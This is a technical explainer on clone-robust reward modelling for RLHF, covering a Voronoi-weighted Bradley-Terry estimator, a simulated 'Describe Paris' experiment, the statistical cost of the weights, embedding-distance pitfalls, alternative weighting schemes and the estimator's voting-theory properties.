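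For the first step, this argument limits the change in any reward to 2/λ times the weight transferred between responses. Both limits shrink in proportion to ε, which is faster than √ε, but they are still loose for copies that are only fairly close. With λ at 0.1, the limit for the first step is about 0.9 when the copy in the square is 0.1 away and about 0.1 when it is 0.01 away. In the a, b, c example, the gap between the top two responses was only 0.12.

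The definition covers one added copy, but someone trying to manipulate the reward might add a hundred. Similar limits apply if all the copies lie within ε of x. A point of S can switch to the group only if x was at most ε farther away than the point's previous nearest response, regardless of the number of copies.

### The "Describe Paris" experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested both fits on generated text, with a population modelled on the a, b, c example. The single task was to describe Paris, and the descriptions focused on romance, art or food. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the descriptions and also played the annotators, who came in three types:

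| Topic | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | really like | mildly interested | very uninterested |
| Art | mildly interested | very uninterested | really like |
| Food | very uninterested | really like | mildly interested |

Romance corresponds to a, art to b and food to c. For each comparison, the researchers drew two topics at random, with repeats allowed, and had the model write a short description of Paris focusing on each. They then drew an annotator type and told the model to choose between the descriptions as a visitor with that type's tastes. They collected 1,000 comparisons this way.

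For a second dataset of 1,000 comparisons, they added "restaurants" to the list of topics as a near-copy of "food" and kept the annotators' instructions the same. Descriptions about eating rose from a third of the total to about half. That is above the 42 per cent at which b overtakes a in the a, b, c example, so art should overtake romance here.

The reward model was a small neural network that took a compressed text embedding of each description as input. To estimate the weights, the researchers drew 100,000 random points from a cube in the embedding space and counted how often each description was nearest. They averaged the results of 20 runs.

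Under the standard fit, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art had the highest in the second. Under the weighted fit, each topic's average stayed roughly the same across the two datasets, and romance had the highest in both. Romance still ranked highest when the researchers replaced the cube with a region closer to the actual embeddings to exclude points that correspond to no sensible answer.

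The experiment goes beyond the theorem, which assumes exact win rates for every pair. Each description appeared in only one comparison, so the network had to learn from similar descriptions what people would think of it. The simulated annotators also did not have to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Procaccia and colleagues suggest that developers could use similarity more explicitly by grouping similar responses into clusters and treating each cluster as a candidate.

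Procaccia and colleagues say that the datasets are large enough to rule out noise as the only explanation for the change, but this is less certain than they suggest. If each simulated annotator always chose the preferred topic, romance would lead art by 3.3 percentage points in average win rate in the first dataset, with a standard error of about 2.5 points. Averaging over 20 runs would reduce this error only if each run used new comparisons, and the paper does not say whether it did. The best reason to believe the result is that the theory predicted which topic would take over.

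The paper also doesn't report the combined weight of the food and restaurant descriptions. The rewards stayed stable, as one would expect if the weighting had reduced that group's influence, but a direct measurement would have been more convincing.

One synthetic prompt can show that the failure is possible with real text and a neural network, and that the weights can prevent it, but not how common the failure is. The researchers chose the tastes that produce the reversal and told the model which topics to write about. They acknowledge that answers to a plain request to describe Paris might not fall into such distinct groups.

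The model's age matters less, because the reversal under the standard fit comes from the annotators' tastes and the mix of topics. A newer model given the same instructions should reproduce the reversal. But its text might be more or less varied, which would change how tightly the descriptions cluster and how well the weights identify near-copies.

### The published version and later work

The preprint dates from January 2025. The version that Procaccia and colleagues presented that July at ICML, a machine-learning conference, has the same definition, theorems, proof and experiment. It adds the explicit assumption that S has finite volume, without which a cell's share of the volume would be undefined.

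The published paper is also worded more carefully than the preprint. In the preprint, the weighted estimator "performs better" in the Paris experiment, while in the published paper it "is more robust". The experiment supports only the second claim, because the researchers compared each estimator's fit on one dataset with its fit on another and had no correct reward to compare either with. In the published abstract, they name manipulation and accidental repetition as reasons a dataset might be unbalanced, and in a new impact statement they call for further study before anyone deploys the method.

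There is no known independent replication of the Paris experiment, and no developer is known to have trained a released model with the weighted estimator. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues, which all three of the method's inventors co-wrote, mentions neither in its discussion of clones. Procaccia and colleagues present their weights as one simple option among many and suggest testing others. Berriaud and Wattenhofer built an alternative that gives near-copies similar weights, but they designed it mainly to combine a benchmark's tasks into one score, where near-copies are tasks that test almost the same thing.

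## What the weights cost in statistical accuracy

Unequal weights usually make an estimate noisier, so robustness to copies requires more data for the same accuracy. If annotators share one set of rewards, the weighted and unweighted fits both approach those rewards as data grows, and the weights only slow convergence. If annotators disagree, the two fits approach different answers, and collecting more data does not remove the difference.

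### What each fit converges to

Suppose every annotator follows the same Bradley-Terry model with rewards r*. Apart from the penalty, a pair x and y contributes to the weighted loss

−w(x) · w(y) · [ p · log σ(g) + (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(g)) ]

where p is x's share of wins against y and g is the fitted gap r(x) − r(y). The bracket is largest when σ(g) = p, whatever the weights in front of it. With unlimited data, p equals σ(r*(x) − r*(y)), so r* is the best choice for every pair at once. No set of positive weights can then favour other rewards. As λ shrinks to zero, the weighted fit converges to r*, up to a constant, and so it is statistically consistent. The argument requires weights that do not depend on who won, and these depend only on where the responses lie.

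When annotators disagree, no single set of rewards suits every pair, and the weights decide which errors matter most. The a, b, c example gives the following values, shifted so that each row has a (weighted) average of zero, with very little regularisation:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the annotators' rewards | 0.23 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| Fit with equal weights | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
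| Fit with weights ¼, ¼ and ½ | 0.04 | 0.14 | −0.09 |

The last row describes both the standard fit after someone copies c and the weighted fit if c's cell covers half of the response space S. Equal weights happen to give the right order here, but the gaps are only half their true size. Each fit finds the single Bradley-Terry model closest to the population's choices, rather than estimating the mean reward. The two fits differ in which comparisons define "closest".

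### Same choices, different mean rewards

Procaccia and colleagues prove that no other method that learns from pairwise win rates can reliably find the mean reward either. For any such method and any size of error, some population of two equally common annotator types produces an error at least that large, even with unlimited data and only two responses.

The proof uses populations in which response a is worth 0 to everybody and wins a third of its comparisons with b. In the simplest population, b is worth ln 2 to both types. In the others, b is worth ln κ to type 1 and ln[(κ + 4)/(2κ − 1)] to type 2, where κ can be arbitrarily large.

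| Population | b's reward, type 1 | b's reward, type 2 | Type 1 chooses a | Type 2 chooses a | Mean reward of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both types alike | 0.69 | 0.69 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.69 |
| κ = 1,000 | 6.91 | −0.69 | 0.1% | 66.6% | 3.11 |
| κ = 1,000,000 | 13.82 | −0.69 | 0.0001% | 66.7% | 6.56 |

Type 1 annotators in the second population already choose b 99.9 per cent of the time, so doubling the strength of their preference barely changes their choices but doubles their contribution to the mean. A method that uses only a's one-third share must return the same gap for all three populations, and the Bradley-Terry fit returns 0.69. Any single value, including this one, misses either the first population's mean or the third's by at least 2.9.

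Even the order of the responses can be wrong. Suppose 30 per cent of annotators prefer a by 10 points and the rest prefer b by 3. Response a wins only a third of its comparisons with b, although its mean reward is 0.9 higher.

Weighting does not cause this problem. With two responses there is only one pair, so the weights multiply the whole comparison term without moving its minimum. Halpern and colleagues trace the problem to the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. If the curve were a straight line, the average choice probability would determine the average gap, but any other shape compresses some gaps more than others. Additional responses can provide more information. Procaccia and colleagues note that their theorem is compatible with earlier work that recovers mixtures of ranking models from enough alternatives.

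### Why unequal weights add noise

When the model is correct, maximum likelihood has the smallest possible variance in large samples, and reweighting can only increase it. For example, suppose a reward model has a single adjustable number, g, the extra reward for a polite reply. Annotators compare one blunt reply with each of ten polite ones, ten times each. Nine of the polite replies are wordings of the same answer, so together they get the same weight as the tenth. The data then consist of 90 comparisons of weight 1/9 and 10 of weight 1.

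Write ω for the weight of a comparison. The fit chooses the g at which the weighted wins of the polite replies equal the wins it predicts. In a large sample, the variance of that g is approximately

[ Σ ω² / (Σ ω)² ] · 1 / [ σ(g) · (1 − σ(g)) ]

The squared weights come from the noise in the outcomes, and the sum in the denominator measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. With several parameters, the formula becomes a noise matrix multiplied on both sides by the inverse of the curvature matrix, which statisticians call the sandwich variance.

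With n equal weights, the first factor is 1/n. The quantity (Σω)²/Σω² is therefore the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would be as informative. Here it is (10 + 10)² / (90/81 + 10) = 400/11.1 = 36. If g is close to zero, its standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.33, because ten comparisons now have half of the total weight.

The weights reduce accuracy because the fit uses all 100 comparisons to estimate the same number. If each polite reply had its own unrestricted reward and λ were negligible, the fit could match each reply's win rate against the blunt one separately, and the weights would have no effect. Neural networks are closer to the case with one shared number, since they use the same parameters to score every response.

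Weighting can reduce statistical accuracy even when there are no near-copies. Suppose the responses fall at random along a line. A response's weight depends on the size of its cell, which is half the gap to its left neighbour plus half the gap to its right neighbour. Random gaps vary a lot, so the average squared weight is about 1.5 times the square of the average weight. Each comparison multiplies two weights, so if each response appears only once, the ratio for comparisons is about 1.5², or 2.25. The effective sample size is then about 44 per cent of the actual one. The figure would differ in other spaces, but chance clustering always makes the weights somewhat uneven.

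### When one reward cannot fit everyone

Statisticians have studied the same trade-off as covariate shift, where the training cases are distributed differently from the cases that matter. Here, the training cases are pairs of responses that developers happened to sample, and the cases that matter are pairs spread evenly over S. Cells tend to be large where samples are sparse, so the weights roughly correct for the difference.

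Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved that weighting is unnecessary if the model is correct. Ordinary maximum likelihood then predicts the target cases as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. Their examples include logistic regression, which is equivalent to the Bradley-Terry fit when rewards are linear in a response's features. They also confirm Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 result that weighting increases the variance in this case.

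If the model is wrong, ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer for the target, while weighted maximum likelihood converges to the best available answer. Ge, Tang and colleagues also show that weighting can be optimal, but only for a specially constructed example, which does not show that weighting is the best method whenever annotators disagree.

A network of any size gives each response a single number, and no three numbers can reproduce preferences in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. The argument for the standard fit, that modern models are flexible enough to be approximately correct, therefore fails for conflicting preferences.

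The polite replies show how much error in the model it takes to justify the weights. Suppose the reward for politeness varies from one answer to another with standard deviation s, while wordings of the same answer share the same value. The goal is the average over answers. When g is near zero, the variances are about

- 0.82 · s² + 0.04 for the standard fit, which gives 90 per cent of the weight to one answer;
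- 0.50 · s² + 0.11 for the weighted fit, which gives each answer half.

The weighted fit is more accurate once s exceeds about 0.47. Below that, the standard fit's lower noise outweighs its dependence on a single answer. Weighting is therefore most useful where answers or annotators differ in ways the reward model cannot represent, and mostly wastes data where everyone agrees. A real dataset probably contains both kinds of prompt.

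### The two effects of the penalty

The robustness proof relies on the penalty λ, but the penalty also pulls rewards towards zero. The next table shows both effects. The second column gives the fitted gap between two equally weighted responses whose true gap is 1. The other columns give the largest change in any reward that the win-rate equations permit when adding a copy of (1, 1) to the unit-square example shifts the weights.

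| λ | Fitted gap (true gap 1) | Limit, copy 0.1 away | Limit, copy 0.01 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 9 | 1 |

A penalty λ large enough to make the guarantee tight removes most of the signal. Statistical consistency requires λ to approach zero as the data grow, which makes the guarantee vacuous.

The guarantee is often pessimistic, however, because comparisons also constrain the rewards. In the a, b, c example, changing the weights from a third each to ¼, ¼ and ½ moves no reward by more than 0.14, even with very little regularisation. The guarantee's limit at λ = 0.01 would be 33.

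The published bound also grows as the smallest weight shrinks, which is the source of the gap in the proof. If a copy lies a distance ε to the left of the original at (1, 1) in the square, the original's weight falls to ε/4, but the corrected bound stays the same however close the copy is.

The published limit on the size of a reward has the same weakness. At λ = 0.1, it rises from 7.5 for a response with weight 0.375 to 92 for one with weight 0.0025. The magnitude of a reward can never actually exceed 1/(2λ), which is 5 here. Under the fitted model, the top-scoring response wins at least half its comparisons on average. Its actual win rate is at most 1, so λ times its reward is at most ½. This bound doesn't depend on the response's weight, so with exact win rates even an edge response keeps a sensible reward.

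With limited data, the weights can increase sampling error. Suppose annotators have compared (1, 1) with (0, 0) 1,000 times, with each winning about half, and someone adds the copy at (0.9, 1) with only ten comparisons. Before the addition, sampling error in the 1,000 comparisons gives (0, 0)'s weighted win rate a standard error of about 0.006. Afterwards, the copy takes 94 per cent of the weight it shares with (1, 1), and the standard error from these comparisons rises to about 0.06. This happens because the loss uses win rates without accounting for how many comparisons produced them. Developers could instead multiply each comparison by the weights of the two responses, which would give the 1,000 older comparisons more influence, but the result would again depend on how often each response was sampled.

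### How much data is enough

Procaccia and colleagues do not prove a finite-sample rate, which is a formula for how the error falls as the number of comparisons grows. Their guarantee assumes exact win rates. Measuring one win rate near 50 per cent with a standard error of one percentage point takes 2,500 comparisons. At 2,500 comparisons per pair, the 499,500 pairs formed by 1,000 responses would need about 1.25 billion comparisons.

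The win-rate equations only require accurate estimates of each response's weighted average win rate, so the estimates for individual pairs can be much less accurate. The argument that repairs the robustness proof also shows that if every average is accurate to within η, no reward is off by more than η/λ. With equal weights, measuring all 1,000 averages with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 1.25 million comparisons against randomly chosen opponents. At λ = 0.1, an error of one percentage point in an average could still move a reward by 0.1, which is close to the gap between a and b in the running example.

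This does not help when each response appears in only one comparison, as in the Paris experiment, because every observed win rate is then 0 or 1. No theorem covers the weighted estimator in that setting. The finite-sample result of Ge, Tang and colleagues does not apply because it assumes that the correct weights are known and have a fixed upper limit. Here the weights come from the same sample as the comparisons, and one isolated response can take most of S.

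### Asking each annotator more than one question

Developers could learn some of what pairwise data leaves out by changing the questions or recording who answered them. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) asked how many comparisons each person has to make. They assume that a response's value to a person is the inner product of its embedding and a unit vector θ of that person's priorities. They also assume that, for any direction, researchers can find two responses whose embeddings differ in that direction.

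One comparison per person is then enough to estimate the mean utility. The researchers choose a random direction q for each person, record q if the person prefers the first response and zero otherwise, and average the results. For any one person, averaging over the possible directions cancels the components at right angles to θ and leaves a multiple of θ. In two dimensions the multiple is 1/π, so multiplying the average over many people by π gives the population's mean θ. The number of people needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. A version of the result holds when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

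This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, whose populations include annotators with preferences 20 times as strong as other people's. Giving every θ the same length rules out such differences. Doing so is a decision to count everyone's preferences as equally strong overall, and if people answer without noise, their comparisons can't show whether those strengths are in fact equal.

Copies do no harm in this scheme because the researchers spread their questions evenly over all directions. With an existing dataset, they would have to reweight the comparisons to imitate an even spread, which would again reduce the effective sample size.

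One comparison per person cannot show how far people disagree. If half the population has priorities θ and the other half has −θ, every comparison splits 50–50, whatever θ is. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. Without information about annotators, no estimator that minimises a sum of losses over individual comparisons can consistently estimate how much reward gaps vary between people. The standard and weighted fits both minimise such a sum.

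Asking each person the same question twice helps distinguish disagreement from indifference. People in two firmly opposed camps give the same answer both times, whereas if everyone is indifferent and chooses at random, half of them change their answer. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) uses this difference to measure persistent disagreement, and adds an option to abstain to measure how many people have no preference that a forced choice could capture. The paper tests the method only on synthetic data, and real annotators might remember their first answer and repeat it.

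Under the assumptions of Ge, Halpern and colleagues, two different comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of priorities, but the amount of data needed can be enormous. Their bound for estimating the distribution's third moment, which describes how lopsided it is, grows with the square of the number of dimensions d if each person answers three questions, but with (d + 1)¹¹ if each answers two. In ten dimensions, these factors are 100 and about 285 billion. The researchers also show that a single question about whether a preference is strong can identify the distribution for almost any definition of "strong", but they give no sample size.

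Repeated questions would also distinguish some of the populations in the impossibility proof. A person chooses a twice with probability 11.1 per cent if both types are alike, compared with 22.2 per cent if κ is 1,000. But raising κ to a million more than doubles b's mean reward while changing the 22.2 per cent figure by less than 0.07 percentage points, so detecting the change reliably would take more than a million annotators. Distinguishing between very strong preferences therefore requires some other signal, and Halpern and colleagues point to work that uses the time people take to answer.

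Choices among three responses reveal correlations between the responses' utilities, which are more directly related to clones. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that the utilities of different responses follow a joint normal distribution across choices. They prove that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal these correlations, and propose asking people for the best of three.

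Suppose three responses tie in every pairwise comparison. If their utilities are independent and equally variable, each is the favourite a third of the time. If two of them are near-copies whose utilities rise and fall together, the third is the favourite half the time and each copy a quarter of the time. Developers could therefore use best-of-three choices to identify near-copies from people's reactions rather than from an embedding. They would have to fit a model that allows for correlated utilities, which the standard model for longer lists does not.

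## Choosing a distance and computing the weights

Developers choose a distance between texts and a space S of possible responses, and the weighted fit depends on both. Halpern and colleagues conclude that developers no longer have to search for duplicates but must specify when two responses count as close.

### When embeddings misjudge closeness

Developers usually measure closeness with text embeddings, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that what an embedding model treats as similar depends entirely on its training. Most models respond strongly to topic and weakly to the word "not". *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Eight of nine models placed the negation closer to the original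 than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed the two equally close.

One of the eight models gave the negation a cosine similarity of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82, where 1 means that two embeddings point the same way. The weighted estimator uses straight-line distance, which for embeddings of length 1 is √(2 − 2 · cosine), so the negation is 0.35 away and the paraphrase 0.60. Other sentences show the same problem. Cao found that, among sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the models put a sentence closer to its negation than to its partner about 23 per cent of the time.

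Newer models still make this kind of error. Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, tested eleven models released between 2021 and 2026 on film reviews. A simple classifier using the embeddings could tell praise from criticism with up to 91 per cent accuracy. Yet the average cosine similarity of two reviews with the same sentiment exceeded that of two with opposite sentiments by only 0.003 to 0.064. The embeddings contain information about sentiment, but the distance between them hardly reflects it. A small extra network trained on labelled reviews made the distance reflect sentiment, but lowered scores on a standard test of general similarity by 38 to 41 points out of 100. Keeping the original embedding alongside the new one reduced the loss to between 2 and 12 points.

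Embeddings also separate texts that belong together. *PTEB* (2025) used language models to paraphrase the texts in embedding benchmarks, and every embedding model's average score fell. In an example from *What is in a name?* (2025), most models placed a story closer to a different story about a character with the same name than to the same plot with new names.

Errors in the distance affect the weighted fit in two ways. If the answers "yes" and "no" lie close together, they share weight as if they were copies and together count as roughly one opponent in every other answer's average. Paraphrases that lie far apart keep separate weights, so adding duplicates still changes the fit.

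The formal guarantee still holds despite these errors, but it is weaker because it depends on K, the limit on how fast any annotator's rewards change with distance. If an annotator gives the polar-bear sentence and its negation rewards 5 points apart, K must be at least 14. With K at 14, the rewards for the sentence and its paraphrase could differ by almost 9 points.

### Similar in what respect?

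Similarity depends on what the reader is looking for, so a better embedding would not settle the choice of distance. *C-STS* (Deshpande, Jimenez et al., 2023) compares a sentence about a large green ball bouncing on a street with one about a small green avocado that somebody bought. The sentences are similar if the question is about colour, but not if it is about size. The paper models an overall similarity judgment as a weighted average over such aspects, with weights that each judge chooses without stating them.

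They therefore collected 18,908 similarity judgments, each about a named aspect. SimCSE, a sentence-embedding model, had a correlation of 47.5 out of 100 with people's judgments on this test, compared with 88.1 on an ordinary similarity test. Poor labels may explain part of the gap. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) relabelled the validation set and found discrepancies in 55 per cent of cases.

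Later methods build the aspect into the embedding. *Out-of-the-Box Conditional Text Embeddings from Large Language Models* (2025) names the aspect in a prompt to a language model. *CASE* (2025) embeds the aspect in the context of each sentence, then subtracts the embedding of the aspect alone. Developers could use such methods to measure whether two responses give the same advice, regardless of their length.

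Developers still have to choose the aspects, and the distance must cover everything that matters to any annotator. For example, two responses that give the same advice in different tones are copies for annotators who care only about the advice, but not for those who care about tone. Developers can hardly know what matters to every annotator before they collect preferences. They could avoid embeddings by judging closeness from votes, as Delemazure does, but that requires far more comparisons per response than RLHF datasets usually contain.

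### Estimating the volumes

Computing the exact volume of each Voronoi cell is easy on a line or in a square, but not in the space of a text embedding. With m responses in d dimensions, the number of cell corners can grow roughly as m^(d/2). Even an undivided cube in 1,500 dimensions has 2^1500 corners. Procaccia and colleagues therefore draw N random points from S and estimate each response's weight as the share of those points that are closer to it than to any other response.

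An estimated weight has a standard error of √(w(1 − w)/N), where w is the true weight and N is the number of sampled points. This error does not depend directly on the number of dimensions, although the time needed to calculate each distance does. The Paris experiment used 100,000 points for about 2,000 descriptions, an average of 50 each, so a typical weight has a standard error of about 14 per cent of its value. The relative error is larger for smaller weights. A description with a true weight of one in 100,000 has a 37 per cent chance of getting no points, in which case the comparisons that involve it have no effect on the fit.

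The next table shows the estimated computing resources needed for a dataset with a million prompts, four responses to each, and embeddings of 1,536 numbers. Developers could weight the responses to each prompt separately, as Halpern and colleagues do in their version of the theorem, or pool all four million responses.

| Setting | Responses sharing the weight | Random points | Typical error in a weight | Multiplications |
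|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris experiment | 2,000 | 100,000 | 14% | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Each prompt separately | 4 | 10,000, reused for every prompt | 2% | 6 × 10¹³ |
| All prompts pooled | 4 million | 200 million | 14% | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Computing time is not much of an obstacle. A processor that performs 10¹⁴ multiplications per second would need less than a second for row two and about three and a half hours for row three.

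Having so few responses per prompt is a more serious problem. With only two, the weights can change how much the prompt counts when training a network on all prompts together, but they cannot correct for duplicates within the prompt. Pooling responses across prompts would reveal recurring answers, but it would also give extra weight to answers to unusual prompts. The weighted averages would also depend mostly on comparisons between answers to different questions, which annotators do not make.

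### The space around the embeddings

In the main Paris experiment, S was a unit cube, which fits text embeddings poorly. The embeddings came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which places every embedding on a sphere of radius 1. The researchers then applied principal component analysis, which moves the average embedding to zero and rotates the axes, and kept 1,500 coordinates. Most of the descriptions then lie within a distance of 1 from zero. If the cube runs from 0 to 1 in each coordinate, as in the researchers' two-dimensional example, a random point in it is about 22 from zero.

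When the random points are that far away, the nearest description is usually one on the cube's side of the cluster. If two descriptions are equally far from zero, with coordinates as likely to be negative as positive, one of them is on average nearer to five out of every six random points because of the direction in which the cube lies. That direction is arbitrary, because principal component analysis does not determine which end of an axis is positive. Reversing an axis leaves all distances between descriptions unchanged but can shift the weight to different descriptions.

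The theorem holds for any fixed S of finite volume, so a close enough copy would still have little effect on the ranking. But the ranking itself may depend on which S happens to be used.

The researchers' second region consists of all points whose coordinates lie within a factor of two of some description's coordinates. This puts a box around each description, so S grows whenever a description is added, but the theorem assumes that S stays fixed. The boxes also differ enormously in size. In 1,500 dimensions, making all of a description's coordinates 1 per cent larger makes its box about three million times as big. Picking a description at random and then a point in its box would remove this imbalance, but each near-copy would then add points of its own, so duplicates would again carry extra weight.

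The surface of the sphere is a more natural choice, because it favours no direction. Suppose there are three responses, two of them paraphrases with a cosine similarity of ρ, and the third has a similarity of 0.5 to both. The third response then gets a weight of

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

This weight is a third when ρ is 0.5 and a half when the paraphrases are identical. It rises slowly at first, to 0.43 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.48 at ρ = 0.99, so paraphrases must be very close to count as one response. Most directions on the sphere also correspond to no sensible text, so the weights still depend on regions where nobody would write a response.

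### Outliers, accidental and planted

Each response's weight is proportional to the volume of its cell, so isolated responses gain influence. Suppose S is the interval from 0 to 1, with responses at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The cell boundaries fall halfway between neighbours, at 0.15 and 0.55, so the weights are 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45. The response at 0.9 gets three times the weight of the one at 0.1.

This is reasonable if the isolated response represents a view that the developers sampled too rarely, but the response could also be garbled or in the wrong language. If everyone rejects it, the harm is limited, since beating it adds the same amount to every other response's average. It can still affect the ranking by taking space from only some of the other responses.

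An outlier does more damage if some responses beat it more often than others do. In the a, b, c example, a leads b by 0.53 to 0.50 under equal weights, and b does much better than a against c. Suppose an attacker adds a rewritten version of c, perhaps a poem, that the embedding places far from everything else but annotators like exactly as much as c. If this new response gets 45 per cent of the weight and the others share the rest equally, b leads by 0.56 to 0.49. A share of about 14 per cent is enough to put b ahead. The weighted fit protects against copies that the embedding places close to the original, so a manipulator has a reason to disguise them.

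In the opposite attack, the attacker places a copy between a response and the rest of S, and the copy takes nearly all of the original's weight. The attacker may also have supplied the comparisons with the copy, which then largely replace comparisons with the original.

Limiting the range of weights would reduce both risks. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) does this in a different setting, training language models to find varied solutions to problems. It divides each solution's weight by f^α, where f is the number of sampled solutions that use the same strategy and α is between 0 and 1. Among K samples, no solution can count more than K times as much as another. Values of α below 1 tighten this limit but let duplicates increase a strategy's total weight. At α = ½, for example, four solutions that share a strategy together count as much as two solutions with unique strategies.

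### Berriaud and Wattenhofer's alternative

Berriaud and Wattenhofer, who presented their paper at the 2026 AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, started from the properties that weights ought to have. Besides requiring every weight to be positive, they ask for:

- **Symmetry:** responses with interchangeable positions in the pattern of distances get equal weights.
- **Continuity:** moving every response slightly changes each weight only slightly.
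- **Clone-proofness:** near-copies get similar weights, and adding one hardly affects responses beyond a chosen distance.

Their construction draws a ball of radius r around each response. Every point inside at least one ball counts equally, and its contribution is divided equally among the responses whose balls contain it. A response's weight is its share of the total contribution. The table applies this to the three responses on the line.

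| Response | Voronoi weight | Balls, r = 0.05 | Balls, r = 0.1 | Balls, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The two neighbours now get equal weights, and there is no need to draw a boundary around S, although someone still has to choose r or average over several values. With m responses, each gets a weight of at least 1/m², and if k of the balls do not overlap, each gets at most 1/k. These bounds limit the influence of a planted outlier.

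The disadvantage appears when someone copies a response that has neighbours. With r = 0.1, a very close copy of the response at 0.2 raises the joint weight of original and copy from 0.30 to 0.33, and the weight at 0.1 falls from 0.30 to 0.27. Moving the copy closer does not reverse this shift, whereas under Voronoi weights the shift would vanish. If developers used the ball weights in the reward fit, they would lose the guarantee of robustness whenever another response lies within 2r of the copied one. Berriaud and Wattenhofer accept this loss in order to give near-copies similar weights.

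Their method is harder to compute, too. The balls can overlap in up to 2^m combinations, so the method also uses random sampling. For four responses, an accuracy of 0.01 and 95 per cent confidence, their theorem requires about 357,000 points per response. A standard bound for the Voronoi method requires about 25,000 points in total.

High dimensions also make near-copies hard to discount. In 1,536 dimensions, two balls whose centres are a tenth of a radius apart share only about 5 per cent of their volume, so two near-copies at that distance each keep almost full weight. The balls share half their volume only if their centres are within about a thirtieth of a radius. For the polar-bear paraphrases, which are 0.60 apart, that would require a radius of about 17, but no two embeddings of length 1 are more than 2 apart. Developers would probably have to reduce the number of dimensions before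 computing the weights.

### Cheaper options

Developers could also group responses that are within a cut-off distance of each other, give each group the same total weight, and divide that weight equally among its members. With a cut-off of 0.15, the three responses on the line get weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. With a cut-off just under 0.1, each gets a third.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) groups replies without embeddings, putting them in the same group if each one entails all the others according to a language-inference model. This should separate a sentence from its negation, but ten replies require 90 checks instead of ten embeddings. The paper uses the groups to recreate an earlier method of generating training comparisons, which takes the "preferred" reply from the largest group if that group contains at least four of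 the ten replies. The method therefore uses repetition as a sign of quality, which is the opposite of clone-robustness.

Density weighting avoids a sharp cut-off by dividing each response's weight by an estimate of how crowded its surroundings are. It needs no random points and no boundary for S. For the pooled dataset of four million responses, it would take about a fiftieth as many multiplications as the Voronoi method. However, Berriaud and Wattenhofer warn that density estimates get worse in high dimensions.

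| Method | Does the effect of a near-copy vanish as it gets closer? | Do near-copies get similar weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Merging exact duplicates only | No | Yes |
| Equal weight per group | Only if the original was alone in its group | Yes, within a group |
| Density weighting | Only if the original had no close neighbours | Yes |
| Overlapping balls | Only if no other response lies within 2r | Yes |
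| Voronoi cells | Yes | No |

Developers can merge exact duplicates before applying any of the other methods. If the answers form tight groups with wide gaps between them, the last four methods all keep each group's total weight nearly constant when someone adds a copy, so simple grouping is enough. If there are no clear gaps between different kinds of answers, only Voronoi cells keep the guarantee.

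## Majority rule, merged electorates and clone-resistant voting rules

However developers compute the weights, the weighted fit ranks each response x by its weighted average win rate,

W(x) = Σ w(y) · p(x ≻ y)

If every response can have its own reward and the win rates are exact, this formula determines which of voting theory's standard properties the fit has. The standard fit is the special case with equal weights. Procaccia and colleagues prove robustness to clones but do not examine the other properties, so the other results in the table below are derived from the formula and are not published theorems.

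### The weighted estimator, property by property

| Property | Standard estimator | Weighted estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Yes | Yes |
| Neutrality | Yes | No |
| Pareto optimality | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement, if both groups judge the same responses | Yes | Yes |
| Extra support never lowers a response's rank | Yes | Yes |
| A Condorcet winner always comes first | No | No |
| A Condorcet winner never comes last | Yes | Yes |
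| Independence of clones in Tideman's sense | No | No |
| Robustness to approximate clones | No | Yes |

To prove Pareto optimality, suppose every annotator gives x a higher reward than y. Each annotator is then more likely to choose x over any opponent z than to choose y over z, so p(x ≻ z) > p(y ≻ z). This also holds when z is x or y, since a response ties with itself and x beats y more than half the time. Every term in W(x) is therefore larger than the matching term in W(y), whatever the weights. The proof requires a separate reward for each response, and more limited reward models can violate unanimity.

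For reinforcement, suppose a share α of the pooled annotators comes from group 1 and the rest from group 2. Each pooled win rate is α times the first group's rate plus (1 − α) times the second's. The weights depend only on where the responses lie, so they are the same for both groups, and

W(x) = α · W₁(x) + (1 − α) · W₂(x)

If x scores at least as high as y in each group, it scores at least as high in the pool. If it also scores strictly higher in one group, it scores strictly higher in the pool, so the estimator also meets the stronger version of the property.

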